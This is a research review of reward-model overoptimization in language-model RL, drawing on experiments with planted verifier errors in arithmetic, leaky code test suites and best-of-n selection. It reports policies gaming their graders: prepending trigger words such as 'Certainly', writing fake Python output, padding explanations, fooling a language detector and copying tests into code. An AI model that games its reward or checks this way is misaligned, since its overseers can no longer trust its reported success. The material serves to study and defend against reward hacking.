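Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one, in which the improvement at the peak grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Its experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, verifiers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward. It implies steeply diminishing returns, since the 500-fold increase in comparisons across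 this range raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by a factor of only 1.4. For the smallest verifier, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well.

The theory behind this formula treats optimization as picking the best of many random draws with limited information about which is best. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the improvement over the starting policy can be at most

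$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While $K$ is the smaller term, moving further from the starting policy can still raise true reward. Once the data term is smaller, more distance can't raise the ceiling, and the policy risks fitting the verifier's errors. A developer should therefore allow a KL divergence that grows like $\log M$. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so whether this rule holds for trained policies is still open.

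Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the policy's new responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Suppose a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same in each. Adding up the rounds gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

so Gao and colleagues predicted a bonus of $b\,d\log k$ over a single round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a seven-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller verifiers. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but was still present after the fourth, and for most methods the gains were small after the third. A logarithm would also give shrinking gains. But the reward models became more robust with each round, so the assumption of a constant $b$ looks wrong.

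### Runs measured in training steps

More recent experiments plot true reward against training steps, which gives more direct evidence about the order of events. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes. It was right on 79% of held-out pairs. The verifiers were smaller language models trained on the gold model's labels. Some gave a verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. At each step, the policy wrote two stories per prompt, and training made the one the verifier preferred more likely.

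True reward here is an Elo rating, computed from head-to-head comparisons. When a reasoning verifier and a policy each had four billion parameters, the policy's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the final policy would win about 15% of comparisons with its best version. Other runs fell much less. Across eight pairs of matched runs, the average drop from peak to final step was 130 points with reasoning verifiers and 60 with immediate ones. Several of the best runs peaked so close to the end that any real decline would have come after the run ended.

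The story-writing results differ from those of Gao and colleagues on whether policy size affects when true reward peaks. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. In the story-writing experiments with the reasoning verifier, true reward peaked near step 130 for an eight-billion-parameter policy, near step 320 for a four-billion one, and near the end of the run for two smaller ones. Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved less in KL divergence per step, which counts against the explanation that larger policies reach the same divergence in fewer steps. The difference could come from the training method or the type of reward model, but neither study tested enough sizes to settle it.

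A verifier's accuracy is also a worse guide to how well it withstands optimization than earlier work suggested. Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning verifiers were more accurate than immediate ones at every size, yet the immediate verifiers produced a higher peak in true reward in seven of the eight matched pairs. One partly trained reasoning verifier, with 79.2% accuracy, gave better policies than a later version with 82.3%. Accuracy on human-written stories evidently doesn't determine how far true reward will rise once the policy starts writing different stories.

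*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall with rewards based on written grading criteria rather than preference models. But some runs show no rise. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model trained on an imperfect reward answered 42 of 84 held-out questions correctly at step 15, 37 at step 30 and 28 at step 45, while verifier reward increased. Any improvement must have ended within the first 15 of the run's 476 steps.

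### The KL penalty as a form of early stopping

A common safeguard subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to discourage the policy from moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found no sign that this steers the policy towards real improvements and away from exploits. Runs with different penalties had the same true reward at the same distance, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at a shorter distance. They describe the effect as similar to early stopping. Verifier reward at a given distance was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the two rewards was wider.

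If this is right, a penalty only determines where on the curve the policy ends up, and the wrong strength can leave it short of the peak. The story-writing experiments are consistent with this. When Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of a similar constraint, the best true rating rose from 357 under the strongest setting to 1,122 under the weakest. The weakly constrained policy moved much further from its starting point, apparently without reaching the part of the curve where true reward falls.

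Gao and colleagues caution that the equivalence could depend on their training settings, and they could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that standard KL penalties constrain the policy too tightly because they apply to every token. Their method instead penalizes unusual responses as a whole.

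### The same curve without any learning

Best-of-n sampling also makes true reward rise and then fall as the number of responses grows, even though the policy learns nothing and the result for 1,000 responses doesn't depend on any earlier stage. The same shape during training therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy first learned the task and then discovered an exploit.

A simple example shows how true reward can rise and then fall. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses are good and get a verifier reward of 1, 0.1% exploit the verifier and get 2, and the rest get 0. Best-of-n picks an exploit whenever the sample contains one, and otherwise picks a good response if there is one.

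| Responses sampled | Chosen response is good | Chosen response is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |

True reward rises and then falls only because the exploit is rarer than a good response and scores higher. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a fixed policy's responses. The pattern does depend on where the verifier's errors are. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a verifier whose reward is always too high by the same amount still ranks responses perfectly, so selecting by it never lowers true reward. The same paper notes that the theory also allows true reward to fall immediately, or to fall and then recover.

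Something similar could happen in RL if the policy rarely samples the exploit at first. The policy would then learn skill first, but for a different reason than in image classification. If the exploit were common, the order could reverse.

### A peak is not an onset

Exploitation begins before true reward peaks. In the best-of-n formula, the loss term $b\,d^2$ is present from the start. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, it already cancels 20% of the gain at $d = 1$, and at the peak it cancels half. True reward falls once the loss grows faster than the gain, which can happen without a sudden change in either. The two reward curves look more like skill and exploitation growing together than like one following the other. Early on, RL also had a wider gap between verifier reward and true reward than best-of-n did at the same verifier reward, although its true reward later reached a higher peak.

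Gao and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for each trend. If verifier reward is true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score selects partly for high noise. When the two have equal variance, true reward rises only half as much as verifier reward. This slows the rise of true reward but cannot reverse it. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the length at which they stop improving. A reader of the online post about *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* doubted that the two effects can be separated so clearly, and the reply conceded that the distinction is unclear beyond the simple noise case.

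Exploitation can also grow without true reward falling. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on a learned visual reward and used the simulator's records to check what the robots had done. Overall task success rose during training, but so did one kind of failure, which anyone looking only for a fall in true reward would have missed.

### When the gold model is wrong

All of this treats the gold model's scores as the truth, but some are clearly wrong. Of 30,000 answers to the riddle about holes and water, the verifier's highest-scoring one was a pothole, described as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages the surface. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the correct answer, a sponge.

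A response that fools both the verifier and the gold model counts as an improvement. The conference version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore warns that its setup gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the verifier approaches the gold model in size. Larger verifiers could thus look better partly because they share more of the gold model's mistakes, and true reward could peak earlier than measured.

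The story-writing experiments give a concrete reason to worry. Raychev and colleagues found that one policy trained with an immediate-verdict verifier opened 94% of its stories with the same line when its true rating was at its peak. The gold model rated the best immediate-verdict policies well above the best policies trained with reasoning verifiers, but a different, much larger model preferred the immediate-verdict policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons, about what chance would give.

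## Arithmetic problems with planted grading errors

Arithmetic needs no gold model, because a computer can check every answer exactly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues started with a correct verifier for sums and planted one known error at a time. They could then measure at every training step how well the policy did sums and how often it benefited from the error.

The problems are chains of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. In the main runs, the experimenters trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a close variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four responses to each. The experimenters chose the difficulty so that both models started with a true reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 when trained with the correct verifier.

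No problem appeared twice in a run, so the policy couldn't memorize individual wrong answers the way image classifiers memorize wrong labels. It could only exploit grading errors that recurred across problems.

After training, the researchers tested each model on 500 new problems, with 16 responses per problem. The table shows the share of correct answers and how true reward changed during training.

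| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo | True reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Rises |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Rises more slowly |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Rises more slowly |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Rises once the policy drops the format |
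| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Rises along with exploitation, then stalls |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9% | 50.8% | Rises along with exploitation, then stalls |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Rises along with exploitation, then stalls |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Falls to near zero |

### Random errors and rejected right answers

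Random errors mostly slowed training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis, predicts this slowdown whenever a verifier is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also saw performance drop only slightly on average on programming exercises when they flipped up to 30% of rewards at random.

Egashira and colleagues describe all their runs with random errors as delayed, meaning true reward eventually gets close to the clean result. This seems generous for the OLMo run in which the verifier rejected half of the right answers, since it finished 13.5 points below the clean run. Gupta and Joshi classify that run as ending at a lower level. More training might have closed the gap, but the run stopped at step 500.

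Systematically rejecting right answers did little harm. When the verifier rejected right answers in a common formula format, the models first stopped using the format and then learned almost as well as with a correct verifier. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at the start meant nearly every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the verifier's language detector misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

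These models learned a trick for getting past the language check, which has nothing to do with arithmetic, before they got better at arithmetic. This order was hard to avoid because a correct answer received no reward until the response passed that check. The trick also received no reward on its own, so it didn't replace the skill.

### Near misses

The near-miss verifier accepts a wrong answer if its relative error, $|\text{answer} - \text{true value}| / |\text{true value}|$, is below a threshold. For the sum above, a threshold of 0.1 accepts anything between about 71.7 and 87.6, and a threshold of 1 accepts anything between 0 and about 159.3.

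True reward stalled after about step 50, once the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. If the verifier accepts 99% of responses, only about 4% of groups of four contain a rejected response, and the advantages in all other groups are zero. This left the policy with little training signal before it had learned to produce exact answers.

Being stricter hardly helped. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.1 raised final accuracy by only 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.5 for OLMo.

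Some of the rise in true reward may not be new skill either. The accuracies in the table are for a temperature of 1, where temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. The untrained Qwen model got 53.3% of answers right at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 20.6% at 1. About two thirds of Qwen's improvement with the stricter near-miss verifier could therefore have come from responding less randomly. For OLMo, the share is about a third.

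Before training, at least one of OLMo's 16 responses was right on 75.8% of problems. After training with the stricter near-miss verifier, that share fell to 70.4%, even though average accuracy more than tripled. After training with the correct verifier, the share was 96.2%.

Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the true value or only below it. This verifier makes fewer errors at the start of training because it accepts a strictly smaller set of answers. But the false-positive rate again approached 1, and the results were worse than with the symmetric range, especially for OLMo.

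They suggest that one-sided errors push the policy towards over- or underestimating. Suppose a policy can't yet do the sum exactly, and its answers scatter around an average with a standard deviation of 3. With the symmetric range of 71.7 to 87.6, the best average is the midpoint, which is also the true value, and about 99% of answers pass. If only the upper half of the range is accepted, about 50% pass when the average is the true value and about 82% pass when it is 83.6, so the policy does better by consistently overestimating. An exact answer would always pass, but the reward does little to move the policy towards one once it has settled on overestimating.

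Even with symmetric errors, the plateau wasn't always stable. With Dr. GRPO, another variant of the training method, true reward held steady until around step 200 and then fell slightly as the policy gave more answers that were close but wrong. The policy had been earning reward from near misses throughout training, although the true reward curve alone would suggest that it learned the skill first and exploited grading errors later.

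The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did worse. Its true reward collapsed at every threshold tested except 0.0001, where it stayed level. The researchers think this is because the model could already give nearly right answers, so rewarding them didn't encourage it to improve. That would explain why its true reward didn't rise, but not why it fell.

### "Certainly" and "python"

When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy began its responses with the word and then usually did the sum correctly. True reward levelled off, as it did with near misses, because the verifier accepts everything once nearly every response contains the trigger.

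With "python" as the trigger, both models almost stopped giving right answers. They learned a style of response associated with the word, writing Python-like code and making up the output, although they could have added the word to an ordinary solution and kept their accuracy. For the sum above, one such response gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637.

Any early rise in true reward was probably brief. In a milder version, where the trigger worked only 80% of the time, Qwen's true reward was already falling before it began to recover around step 100. This is the closest case in these experiments to a policy learning the exploit and no skill.

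### Conditional advantage

To explain why one word stalled training and the other destroyed it, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \text{mean}\{A^*(y) : y \text{ contains } t\}$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ would get from a correct verifier, and the mean is over all sampled responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be right more often than average.

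In this example, a policy gives five responses to one problem, and two are right. The last two columns show the advantages it would get from a verifier that accepts right answers and any response with the trigger.

| Response | Correct verifier | Trigger "Certainly" | Trigger "python" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right, has "Certainly" | +1.22 | +0.82 | +0.50 |
| 2: right, has neither word | +1.22 | +0.82 | +0.50 |
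| 3: wrong, has "Certainly" | −0.82 | +0.82 | −2.00 |
| 4: wrong, has "python" | −0.82 | −1.22 | +0.50 |
| 5: wrong, has "python" | −0.82 | −1.22 | +0.50 |

The conditional advantage of "Certainly" is the average of +1.22 and −0.82, which is +0.20. For "python" it is −0.82, because both responses that contain the word are wrong.

When "python" is the trigger, the two code responses get a combined push of +1. The three ordinary attempts get a combined push of −1, although two of them are right. Over many steps, ordinary attempts become rare, and the policy loses the responses it could have learned arithmetic from. When "Certainly" is the trigger, training pushes the policy towards a style of response that still includes real attempts at the sum.

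### Sixty trigger phrases

Two words are not enough to establish a pattern, so Egashira and colleagues ran the experiment again with about 60 three-word phrases, training a separate copy of OLMo on each for up to 300 steps. They first estimated how often each phrase occurred, and its conditional advantage, from 10,240 responses by the untrained model. These four runs illustrate the main outcomes:

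| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt and gives no answer |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Solves the sum using the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Solves the sum using the phrase |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solves the sum without the phrase |

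Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage made training collapse, while frequent phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage also led to a plateau, because they became more common as the policy improved. Right answers tend to contain these phrases, so a policy that learns to answer correctly also uses them more, without having to discover the exploit separately, and the verifier then accepts a growing share of wrong answers.

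The results were similar when the verifier accepted any response of a certain length. Most of these errors were hard to exploit, and the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3. The exception was a length of around 300, which responses also settled at when the policy trained with a correct verifier.

Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage became rarer and did no harm. Egashira and colleagues explain that true reward doesn't reinforce them. This explanation must be incomplete, because the faulty verifier rewards the phrase every time it appears. The phrase's rarity may also contribute. If it occurs independently in 5.9% of responses, about 78% of groups of four don't contain it. In those groups, the policy learns only from the contrast between right and wrong answers, which favours the wording of right answers. At 12.8%, the share of groups without the phrase drops to about 58%.

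Even a "rare" phrase that appears in 5% of responses turns up about 13 times in every training step, so these runs don't show what happens with exploits that a policy produces once in a million responses. The boundary between harmless and disastrous phrases looks sharp, because "reason step by" was only about twice as common as "let me verify" and had nearly the same conditional advantage. With a single run per phrase, some of the difference in outcome could be chance. A four-hour time limit also cut 18 of the runs short, one of them at step 186.

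A word's conditional advantage depends on the model and the task. The instruction-tuned model reached a much lower plateau with "Certainly" than the base models did, probably because it often gave right answers without the word. If a policy could run its code, "python" might well have a positive conditional advantage in arithmetic.

### Triggers that work only some of the time

Making the triggers less reliable reduced the damage. When "python" earned the reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger, and true reward rose almost as it did with a correct verifier.

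Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a conditional advantage that is too low. But conditional advantage depends only on true reward, so at the start of training it's the same however often the trigger works. More likely, the policy's own skill overtook the exploit. At first, an ordinary attempt earned a reward about 20% of the time, while a response with the trigger earned one at least 50% of the time. Once the policy could solve more than half of the problems, ordinary attempts earned rewards more often. With an 80% trigger, the policy would need to solve four problems out of five for ordinary attempts to match the exploit, which fits Qwen's early fall and later recovery.

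### Occasional use of a correct verifier

A developer might be able to use a correct verifier for only a small part of training. Egashira and colleagues tested this case by switching between the faulty verifier and the correct one.

For errors that had caused a plateau, using the correct verifier once every 10 steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For "python", that schedule only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing the collapse took the correct verifier on every second step. The difference makes sense given how GRPO works, because near a plateau the policy still gives many right and wrong answers for the correct verifier to tell apart. After a collapse, there are almost no right answers to reinforce. If 0.6% of responses are right, only about 2% of groups of four contain one.

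In most cases the policy went on using the trigger, and the false-positive rate still rose to 1. The faulty verifier then accepted everything and had no further effect on training, so the policy learned arithmetic only from the steps with the correct verifier. Its skill kept growing after exploitation was complete. A policy with a high rate of exploitation may therefore still be learning the task, though it keeps a habit that the correct verifier never discouraged.

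### Predicting the damage before training

The one-sided near misses and the trigger phrases both show that the error rate at the start of training is a poor predictor of the outcome. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for a better one. Their models cite features, such as the user's role, to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out exactly which features mattered in each.

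Before training, the researchers tested each faulty verifier on pairs of explanations and measured its selection error, which is how often it scored the worse one higher. They also recorded whether its scores were too high or too low on average. One verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but not whether any were superfluous. Its scores were too high, and its selection error was 21%. Models trained on it began to pad their explanations with extra features within the first third of a 150-step run. Verifier reward reached 0.94, while true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. With an exact verifier, true reward rose to 0.87.

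Another verifier checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Nearly every response passed, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The near-miss runs had a similar problem after step 50.

These measurements, combined with a short trial run to see how quickly the reward reaches its maximum, predicted the type of outcome across several models and training set-ups. They didn't reliably predict how large the damage would be. Measuring selection error, like measuring conditional advantage, requires a correct verifier for at least a sample of responses, and developers who rely on a faulty verifier may not have a correct one.

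### One task, with errors known in advance

The main results of Egashira and colleagues hold up well within their own setting. The same errors led to delays, plateaus and collapses with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo trained for 250 steps.

It is much less certain whether these findings hold elsewhere. They all come from one kind of arithmetic problem, which an untrained model solves about one time in five. On a harder task, honest attempts would be rewarded less often at the start of training while competing with the same triggers. Most runs also contain only one grading error, and combinations of errors can have unpredictable effects. When a verifier rejected English answers and also accepted "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped producing the trigger, and was only delayed, whereas OLMo collapsed completely.

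The planted errors are also unusually easy to reproduce, since the same word or habit triggers them on every problem. A policy can benefit from the task-bound errors that Zhang studied only if it sees the same exercise again, and the arithmetic runs never repeated a problem.

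## Code problems graded by a flawed real test suite

The errors in a real test suite are usually tied to single exercises, unlike the planted errors in the arithmetic experiments. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang tested whether policies learn to exploit these test-suite errors anyway.

### The same exercises with two sets of tests

Zhang trained each model on the same 250 MBPP exercises in two sets of runs. In one set, the reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise. In the other, it came from the extra tests in MBPP+, an extended version with about a hundred per exercise. Both sets used the same starting model, random seeds and amount of computation, so any consistent difference between them should come from the tests.

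The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, which Zhang trained with GRPO for 400 steps, using five seeds for each set of tests. Zhang repeated the experiment with similarly small DeepSeek and Llama models. To measure skill, Zhang used the extra tests to grade the models on 292 exercises they had not trained on.

Zhang preregistered the main comparisons by writing down the hypotheses, measurements and decision rules before collecting the data. This stops a researcher from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Results from these planned tests are called confirmatory, while results from analyses chosen after seeing the data are called exploratory. Exploratory results need more caution because some patterns will appear by chance.

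The preregistration also records two failed checks. Before the main runs, Zhang checked 24 supposed false positives by hand, and eight of the verdicts depended on faults in the test suites. A second check, of 20 programs, also failed. Zhang then replaced these samples with an audit of every false positive from the Qwen runs.

### Higher training reward, similar skill

Training on the original tests produced a reward 8.37 percentage points higher than training on the extra tests, but almost no difference in skill. On the 292 held-out exercises, the Qwen models trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead. For this confirmatory comparison, Zhang decided in advance to treat a loss of less than 1.5 points as acceptable, and the 95% upper bound on the loss was 0.75. Both groups of models improved on the untrained model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP exercises, so the small difference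 doesn't come from both groups failing to learn.

The reward difference is about what two equally skilled policies would produce. About 8.8% of all programs written during training on the original tests passed those tests but failed the extra ones, so the weaker tests alone should raise the reward by roughly this amount.

The audit confirmed errors in 1,342 of these 2,821 programs, or 47.6%, with an interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests. In one exercise, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have the wrong expected answer. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0 instead of 1. In other cases, a correct program was too slow for the large inputs, or the exercise didn't specify what to do with an empty string.

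The share of confirmed errors is an exploratory result, and it fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then 47.6% as Zhang identified more faults in the extra tests. Still, it means that about 7% of the programs that earned reward were wrong. The other two models gave broadly similar results:

| | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the pre-training audit and later false positives | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Confirmatory |
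| Apparent false positives confirmed as wrong code | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% | Exploratory |
| Groups with a passing program in which every passing program is an apparent false positive | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% | Exploratory |

The effect on skill could still be larger where the tests are weak. On 47 held-out exercises with weak original tests, Qwen did 1.60 points better after training on the extra tests. But this comparison was exploratory, five exercises accounted for 60% of the difference, and DeepSeek did 1.39 points worse, so it is weak evidence of any lasting harm.

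### False positives from the first steps to step 800

The share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not grow over training. It should have grown if the policy had learned to exploit the weak tests. Before training, 15.3% of the Qwen programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, compared with 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

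False positives also stayed on the same exercises. Their distribution across exercises had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the pre-training audit early in training and 0.76 late.

Because 400 steps might be too few, Zhang preregistered new runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models, using three seeds for each set of tests. The main measure, the share of groups in which every passing program was a false positive, did not rise detectably for either model. This was so even though the rate of programs that passed both sets of tests increased by 0.75 points per 100 steps for DeepSeek and 1.26 for Llama, or about 6 and 10 points over the whole run.

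The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek than for Llama because the DeepSeek runs had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 3.4 points over 800 steps, while the Llama runs had about a 37% chance of detecting a rise of four points.

The flat share shows that these policies didn't learn to exploit the tests in the time they had, but a policy that saw the same exercises hundreds of times might. Zhang's published counts imply that each 400-step run produced about 6,400 programs in groups of eight, so each exercise came up only about three times, or about six times in the 800-step runs. A wrong program that passes the tests for only one exercise therefore had few chances to earn reward again. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, a trigger could earn reward in any of the 256 responses at every step.

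### The same errors before training

For 11 exercises with persistent false positives, Zhang also sampled new programs from all three models before training and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang then measured how often these programs gave the wrong output typical of false positives during training.

On 9 of the 11 exercises, this output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. (Combining the models in other ways gives 7 or 10 exercises.) For example, on one exercise it appeared in 63.7% of false positives before training and 61.0% during training.

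The largest exception was an exercise about removing names that start with a lowercase letter, where the typical output rose from 50.0% to 94.5%. But the extra tests add a condition that the instructions don't mention, and they reject programs that follow the instructions. The increase may therefore reflect a model getting better at the exercise.

Two other exploratory results are consistent with this. On the exercise with the most persistent false positives, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, so the policy had not settled on a single wrong program. In the DeepSeek and Llama models, training did not detectably raise the probability of wrong programs more than that of right ones once Zhang compared programs of similar length.

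### One group of eight programs

The advantages GRPO computes help explain why the share of false positives stayed flat. Suppose an exercise asks for the largest number in a list, and all three tests use only positive numbers. A program that starts its maximum at 0 and updates it whenever it finds a larger number passes all three, but it returns 0 instead of −2 for a list that contains only −4 and −2.

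The policy writes eight programs. Three are correct, two start from 0, and three crash. Under the original tests, five programs earn a reward of 1, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48.

| Programs | Advantage, original tests | Advantage, tests with negative numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right | +0.77 | +1.29 |
| 2 that start from 0 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| 3 that crash | −1.29 | −0.77 |

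With the original tests, correct programs and rewarded incorrect programs again get the same advantage, so training makes both more likely and makes programs that crash less likely.

Suppose the policy writes a correct program 30% of the time and an incorrect one that passes the tests 10% of the time, and training doubles both rates. Verifier reward then rises from 40% to 80%, and true reward from 30% to 60%. The gap between them doubles, but false positives are still a quarter of the programs that earn reward. A widening gap can therefore come from the same process that improves skill, without the policy developing any preference for the exploit. The 800-step Llama runs may show a small effect of this kind. According to one of Zhang's two estimates, false positives became slightly more common among all programs in those runs, mostly early on.

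If a group instead contains no right program, only two that start from 0 and six that crash, the first two get +1.73 each and the others −0.58, so only wrong code is reinforced. Groups like this give a policy the clearest opportunity to learn the exploit. They were common on exercises where every passing program in the pre-training audit was a false positive. Among groups with both passing and failing programs, only 14.9% contained a right program on these exercises, compared with 98.8% on exercises where the audit found no false positives.

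Zhang didn't find that these groups became more common, probably because there were few repeats and each faulty program helps on only one exercise.

### Selecting errors and learning an exploit

Zhang concludes that the weak tests select errors the policy already makes. This can happen without any change in the policy, because some of its wrong programs pass the tests from the start and continue to pass. Learning an exploit, by contrast, means that training makes the policy produce false positives more often than its general improvement would explain.

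*The Verification Horizon* (2026) draws a related distinction between false positives that arise passively from poor test coverage and reward hacking, in which a model actively exploits leaked information, for example by downloading the official solution. But an error's origin doesn't determine how training will affect it, because a policy can make an error by accident and then learn to repeat it, as happened with some trigger phrases in the arithmetic experiments.

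Zhang's results are closest to "exploit never". False positives earned reward from the first step, but their share never grew, so the results fit neither "skill first" nor "exploit first".

A threshold for the onset of exploitation would be misleading here. On the 77 exercises that the audit had flagged as weak, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were apparent false positives. On the worst of these exercises, the share was above one half before training began, so a rule that dates onset to the first step above one half would wrongly classify them as "exploit first".

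The effect of an error depends on whether it carries over from one exercise to the next. *The Weakest Link* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on MBPP and a second set of exercises, with the tests visible in the prompt. The model learned to copy the tests into its code, which works on every exercise. It passed 92.0% of the MBPP test exercises but scored only 1.8% on a stricter measure. Gupta and Joshi find a similar pattern across the studies they review, where systematic errors lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm if the policy cannot trigger them.

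### Auditing tests before training

If false positives come from errors the model already makes, developers can look for them before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from each untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. An exercise's leakiness is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. For example, if 10 of the 16 pass the original tests and 4 of those fail the extra ones, leakiness is 0.4.

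This audit predicted fairly well which exercises would later produce false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for Qwen across 216 exercises. The correlation barely changed (0.79) when Zhang accounted for difficulty. About two thirds of the exercises had no measured leakiness. Fixing the tests for 18 exercises would have removed about half of the false positives, although in some cases the extra tests were at fault.

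The audit is less reliable for exercises that the model rarely solves. One exercise had a measured leakiness of zero because all four of its passing programs also passed the extra tests. With so few programs, the true leakiness could have been as high as 0.60. More than half of the programs that later earned reward on that exercise were false positives.

Another approach is to search for wrong solutions that pass the tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write faulty patches (changes to existing code) for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. For 14 tasks, at least one faulty patch passed the tests. This shows that exploits exist, but not that a particular policy would ever write them. Zhang's audit measures how often the policy writes exploits, but it can miss errors that only appear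 once the policy changes.

Both methods require better tests, which are difficult to write. When Rajan used a language model to strengthen the weak suites, the official solution failed 65 of the 105 new tests.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Zhang's conclusions apply to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and to exercises that take a few lines of code. Even there, the experiment could not reliably detect a true skill difference of 0.2 to 1.5 points. For Llama, the interval on held-out MBPP exercises was too wide to rule out a loss of 1.5 points. The 800-step runs also used the same 250 exercises, so they provide little evidence about other tasks.

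Experiments on harder problems suggest that weak tests can do more damage. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports that better tests can greatly improve a model trained with RL on competition-level programming. In a comparison closer to Zhang's, Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Arctic-SWE*, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 4,889 software repair tasks, once with the original tests and once with stronger ones. The model solved 59.1% of the held-out problems at step 200 when trained with the stronger tests, but had not exceeded 55.5% by step 350 with the original ones.

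The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues selected tasks that an audit had flagged because a plausible but wrong patch earned full reward, whereas fewer than a third of Zhang's exercises had measurable leakiness. Some of the tests were extremely weak. One called an image-inversion function but never checked the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. Model size and task length may matter too, and most of the comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* used a single seed.

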